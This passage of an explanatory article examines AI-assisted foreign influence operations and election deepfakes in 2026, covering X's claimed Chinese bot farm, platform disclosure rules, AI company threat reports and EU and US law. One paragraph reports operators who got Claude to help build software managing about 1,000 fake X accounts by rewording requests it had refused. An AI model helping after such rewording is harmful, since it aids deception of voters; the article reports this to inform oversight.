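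A stated level of confidence also applies only to a specific claim. Anthropic had "high confidence" that four users' work reached Russian state media, which it could check against published articles. A claim that the Kremlin ordered a particular story would be harder to establish. Sanctions notices, by contrast, usually state their accusations as fact, although the government doesn't have to prove them in court first.

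### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". Their posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, sometimes with cartoons of operators getting rich.

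X published screenshots but no list of accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. X did not respond to questions for Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

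Linvill had looked for Chinese involvement in the data-centre debate before X's announcement. "We haven't found much," he said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), published in June. After the announcement, he took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. Stan reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (2026) that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. The accounts had each posted two or three times before X suspended them.

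The search covered one hashtag and fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the others may have done better. X could show whether they did by publishing their posts. Linvill's finding also suggests that at least part of the "takedown" happened in January, seven months before X disclosed it.

None of this contradicts the claim that the accounts were Chinese. Linvill and Warren had themselves reported a probable Chinese network on X that February. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) provided stronger support in June. It described ChatGPT users who wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for comic strips about electricity capacity auctions. The comic strips appeared on X with the same hashtag. OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The two companies were probably describing the same campaign,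 although a shared hashtag doesn't prove it.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that these posts came from China, but not that they fuelled opposition to data centres. Although OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centres, it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and notes that real residents were crowding into council meetings. X's announcement had 3.2 million displayed views, so evidently far more people heard about the propaganda from X than saw it.

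Twitter used to give outsiders more data to check. On 26 October 2022, it shared posts with researchers from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterms. Stanford and DFRLab published an analysis six days later. DiResta recalls that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84%) had no likes. Nobody can do the same calculation for X's 200,000 accounts.

### What platforms prohibit and publish

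All four large video platforms ban networks of deceptive accounts, but they differ in how much they disclose about these networks. The table simplifies the main rules.

| | Deceptive accounts | AI-generated video | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | Removes CIB networks | Labels some; removes it if it risks imminent physical harm or interference with voting | Reports with account numbers and origins |
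| **TikTok** | Removes covert influence networks and fake engagement | Requires labels on realistic scenes; bans some fakes of public figures and crises | Lists of networks with account numbers and suspected origins |
| **YouTube** | Removes coordinated influence channels and spam | Requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes; removes some harmful fakes | Google bulletins that count removed channels by campaign |
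| **X** | Suspends accounts under its Authenticity policy | Can label or remove deceptive media likely to cause harm | Occasional announcements |

The rules in the first column apply to accounts and those in the second apply to videos, but none specifically covers false claims that a real video is AI-generated. A fact-check or a note from other users can correct such a claim, but the person who made it can usually keep repeating it.

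Meta publishes enough detail for outsiders to see the size of a network. In March 2026 it reported removing 367 Facebook accounts, three pages and 360 Instagram accounts from an Iran-linked operation aimed at Azerbaijan, according to *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026). But Meta went from quarterly threat reports until early 2025 to one covering two quarters, and then to half-yearly reports in 2026. A network it removes in October could therefore go unmentioned until after a November election, unless Meta issues a separate notice, as it did for Moldova in 2024.

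Companies also help one another investigate. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes an investigation that began with a tip from Google and found links to an operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had already reported. Sharing information makes the companies' attributions better informed but less independent, as with the research groups that examined the Talarico videos.

### What AI companies can see

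AI companies may see an operation being planned, whereas social networks usually see it only once it posts. The operators of the Malaysian platform used Anthropic's model Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Claude refused some requests, including after it identified a dossier as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building.

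Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations and names the firms behind two of them. Anthropic says it can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public research and other companies' data to find out. Investigations also sometimes start with a tip from outside. One from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a user in Bangui who was producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

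OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far material travels. Category One material stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation and the French agency's sites in Category Two because they used several platforms but didn't reach genuine communities. It put the radio operation in Category Four. The ratings make it harder to present a large but unseen network as a success. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't tell from the reports how common misuse is or what a typical case looks like.

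Banning an AI account may stop the next script, but it doesn't remove the fake social media accounts or videos the operators have already made. The operators can also move to another company's model or an open one they run themselves.

### The smaller federal role in 2026

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign influence, arguing that such work curtailed free speech. When Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025, she also argued that this would free its staff for more pressing priorities. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, has also closed.

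Free-speech critics argue that officials who pass posts to a platform may pressure it to delete lawful speech. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership Rogers meant, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, that the partnership thought nine were worth a platform's attention, and that none included a request for censorship. She has a stake in the dispute, but she links to the full documents. A government tip can still feel like pressure, even without a request. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a related lawsuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

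Critics think the government withdrew just as AI made operations easier. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak. Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) also described weaker cooperation with states and industry. The White House responded to Drozdiak by pointing to prosecutions for election crimes and better security for election infrastructure, which are useful but don't tell voters who made a video.

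The government still collects intelligence on foreign campaigns, as Warner's classified briefing shows. It also still tries to counter foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told embassies to do so and endorsed X as an "innovative" tool for this work, according to Tech Policy Press' *X is a Preferred Tool for American Propaganda. What Does It Mean?* (2026).

The change is easiest to see in public warnings. On 1 November 2024, three federal agencies jointly announced that Russian actors had made a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia. In 2026, voters learned of the probable Russian link to the Talarico videos mainly from researchers. The administration's free-speech concern is a serious reason to limit private contact between officials and platforms, but a much weaker reason to stop public warnings, which leave the video online and let people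 judge the evidence.

### European duties

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The measures it suggests include prominent labels on deepfakes. It doesn't require platforms to remove every false video, and when they remove a post, they must give the user a reason and a way to appeal. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

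In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about whether X had verified an account's owner and because it obstructed researchers' access to data. The act gives approved researchers a right to request platform data, but only to study risks within the EU. It would be hard to show such a risk from accounts that complained about American electricity bills.

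Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Evident satire and fiction also need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Companies that make AI generators must also mark their output in a form that software can read. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give companies until 2 December to do this for generators already on the market, and that deadline has now passed.

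The AI Act would probably require a disclosure today on the video of Péter Magyar raging about campaign calls if its maker was working for a party. A private person who made it for fun would be exempt, and so would someone who only reposted it. The Act also would not cover a staged video made without AI, or a politician who falsely claimed that a genuine video was AI-generated.

### American deepfake laws and free speech

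More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws either ban deceptive deepfakes close to a vote or require a disclaimer. Texas, which passed one of the first in 2019, makes it a crime to create and publish a deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The videos of the false Zyon Lewis appeared two weeks before the 2026 election and seem to fit that description. But Texas prosecutors have little chance of arresting someone in St Petersburg, and because the law is aimed at whoever made the video, influencers who only reposted it probably can't be prosecuted under it.

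The laws are easier to enforce against Americans who make political jokes. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. California then passed one law against deceptive election videos and another that required large platforms to block or label them. Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez called most of the first law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", objecting that its required disclaimer would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the first violated the First Amendment, which protects satire and much false political speech, and that the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal rule that shields websites from liability for what users post.

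X has challenged Minnesota's deepfake law on similar grounds. Supporters of such laws can fairly answer that a correction may come too late when a fake appears days before a vote. A narrow law against knowingly impersonating a candidate to give voters the wrong polling date would probably be easier to defend than a general ban on deceptive videos, because a judge wouldn't have to decide whether a political joke was misleading.

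These laws don't cover a candidate who calls a genuine recording a deepfake. If he accuses a named journalist of fabricating it, she might be able to sue for defamation, but a vague remark about AI gives her little to sue over. A 2025 California law could help the owner of a signed recording answer a false denial. From January 2027 it requires large platforms to let users see provenance data attached to a file, and from 2028 it requires new cameras to offer to record that data.
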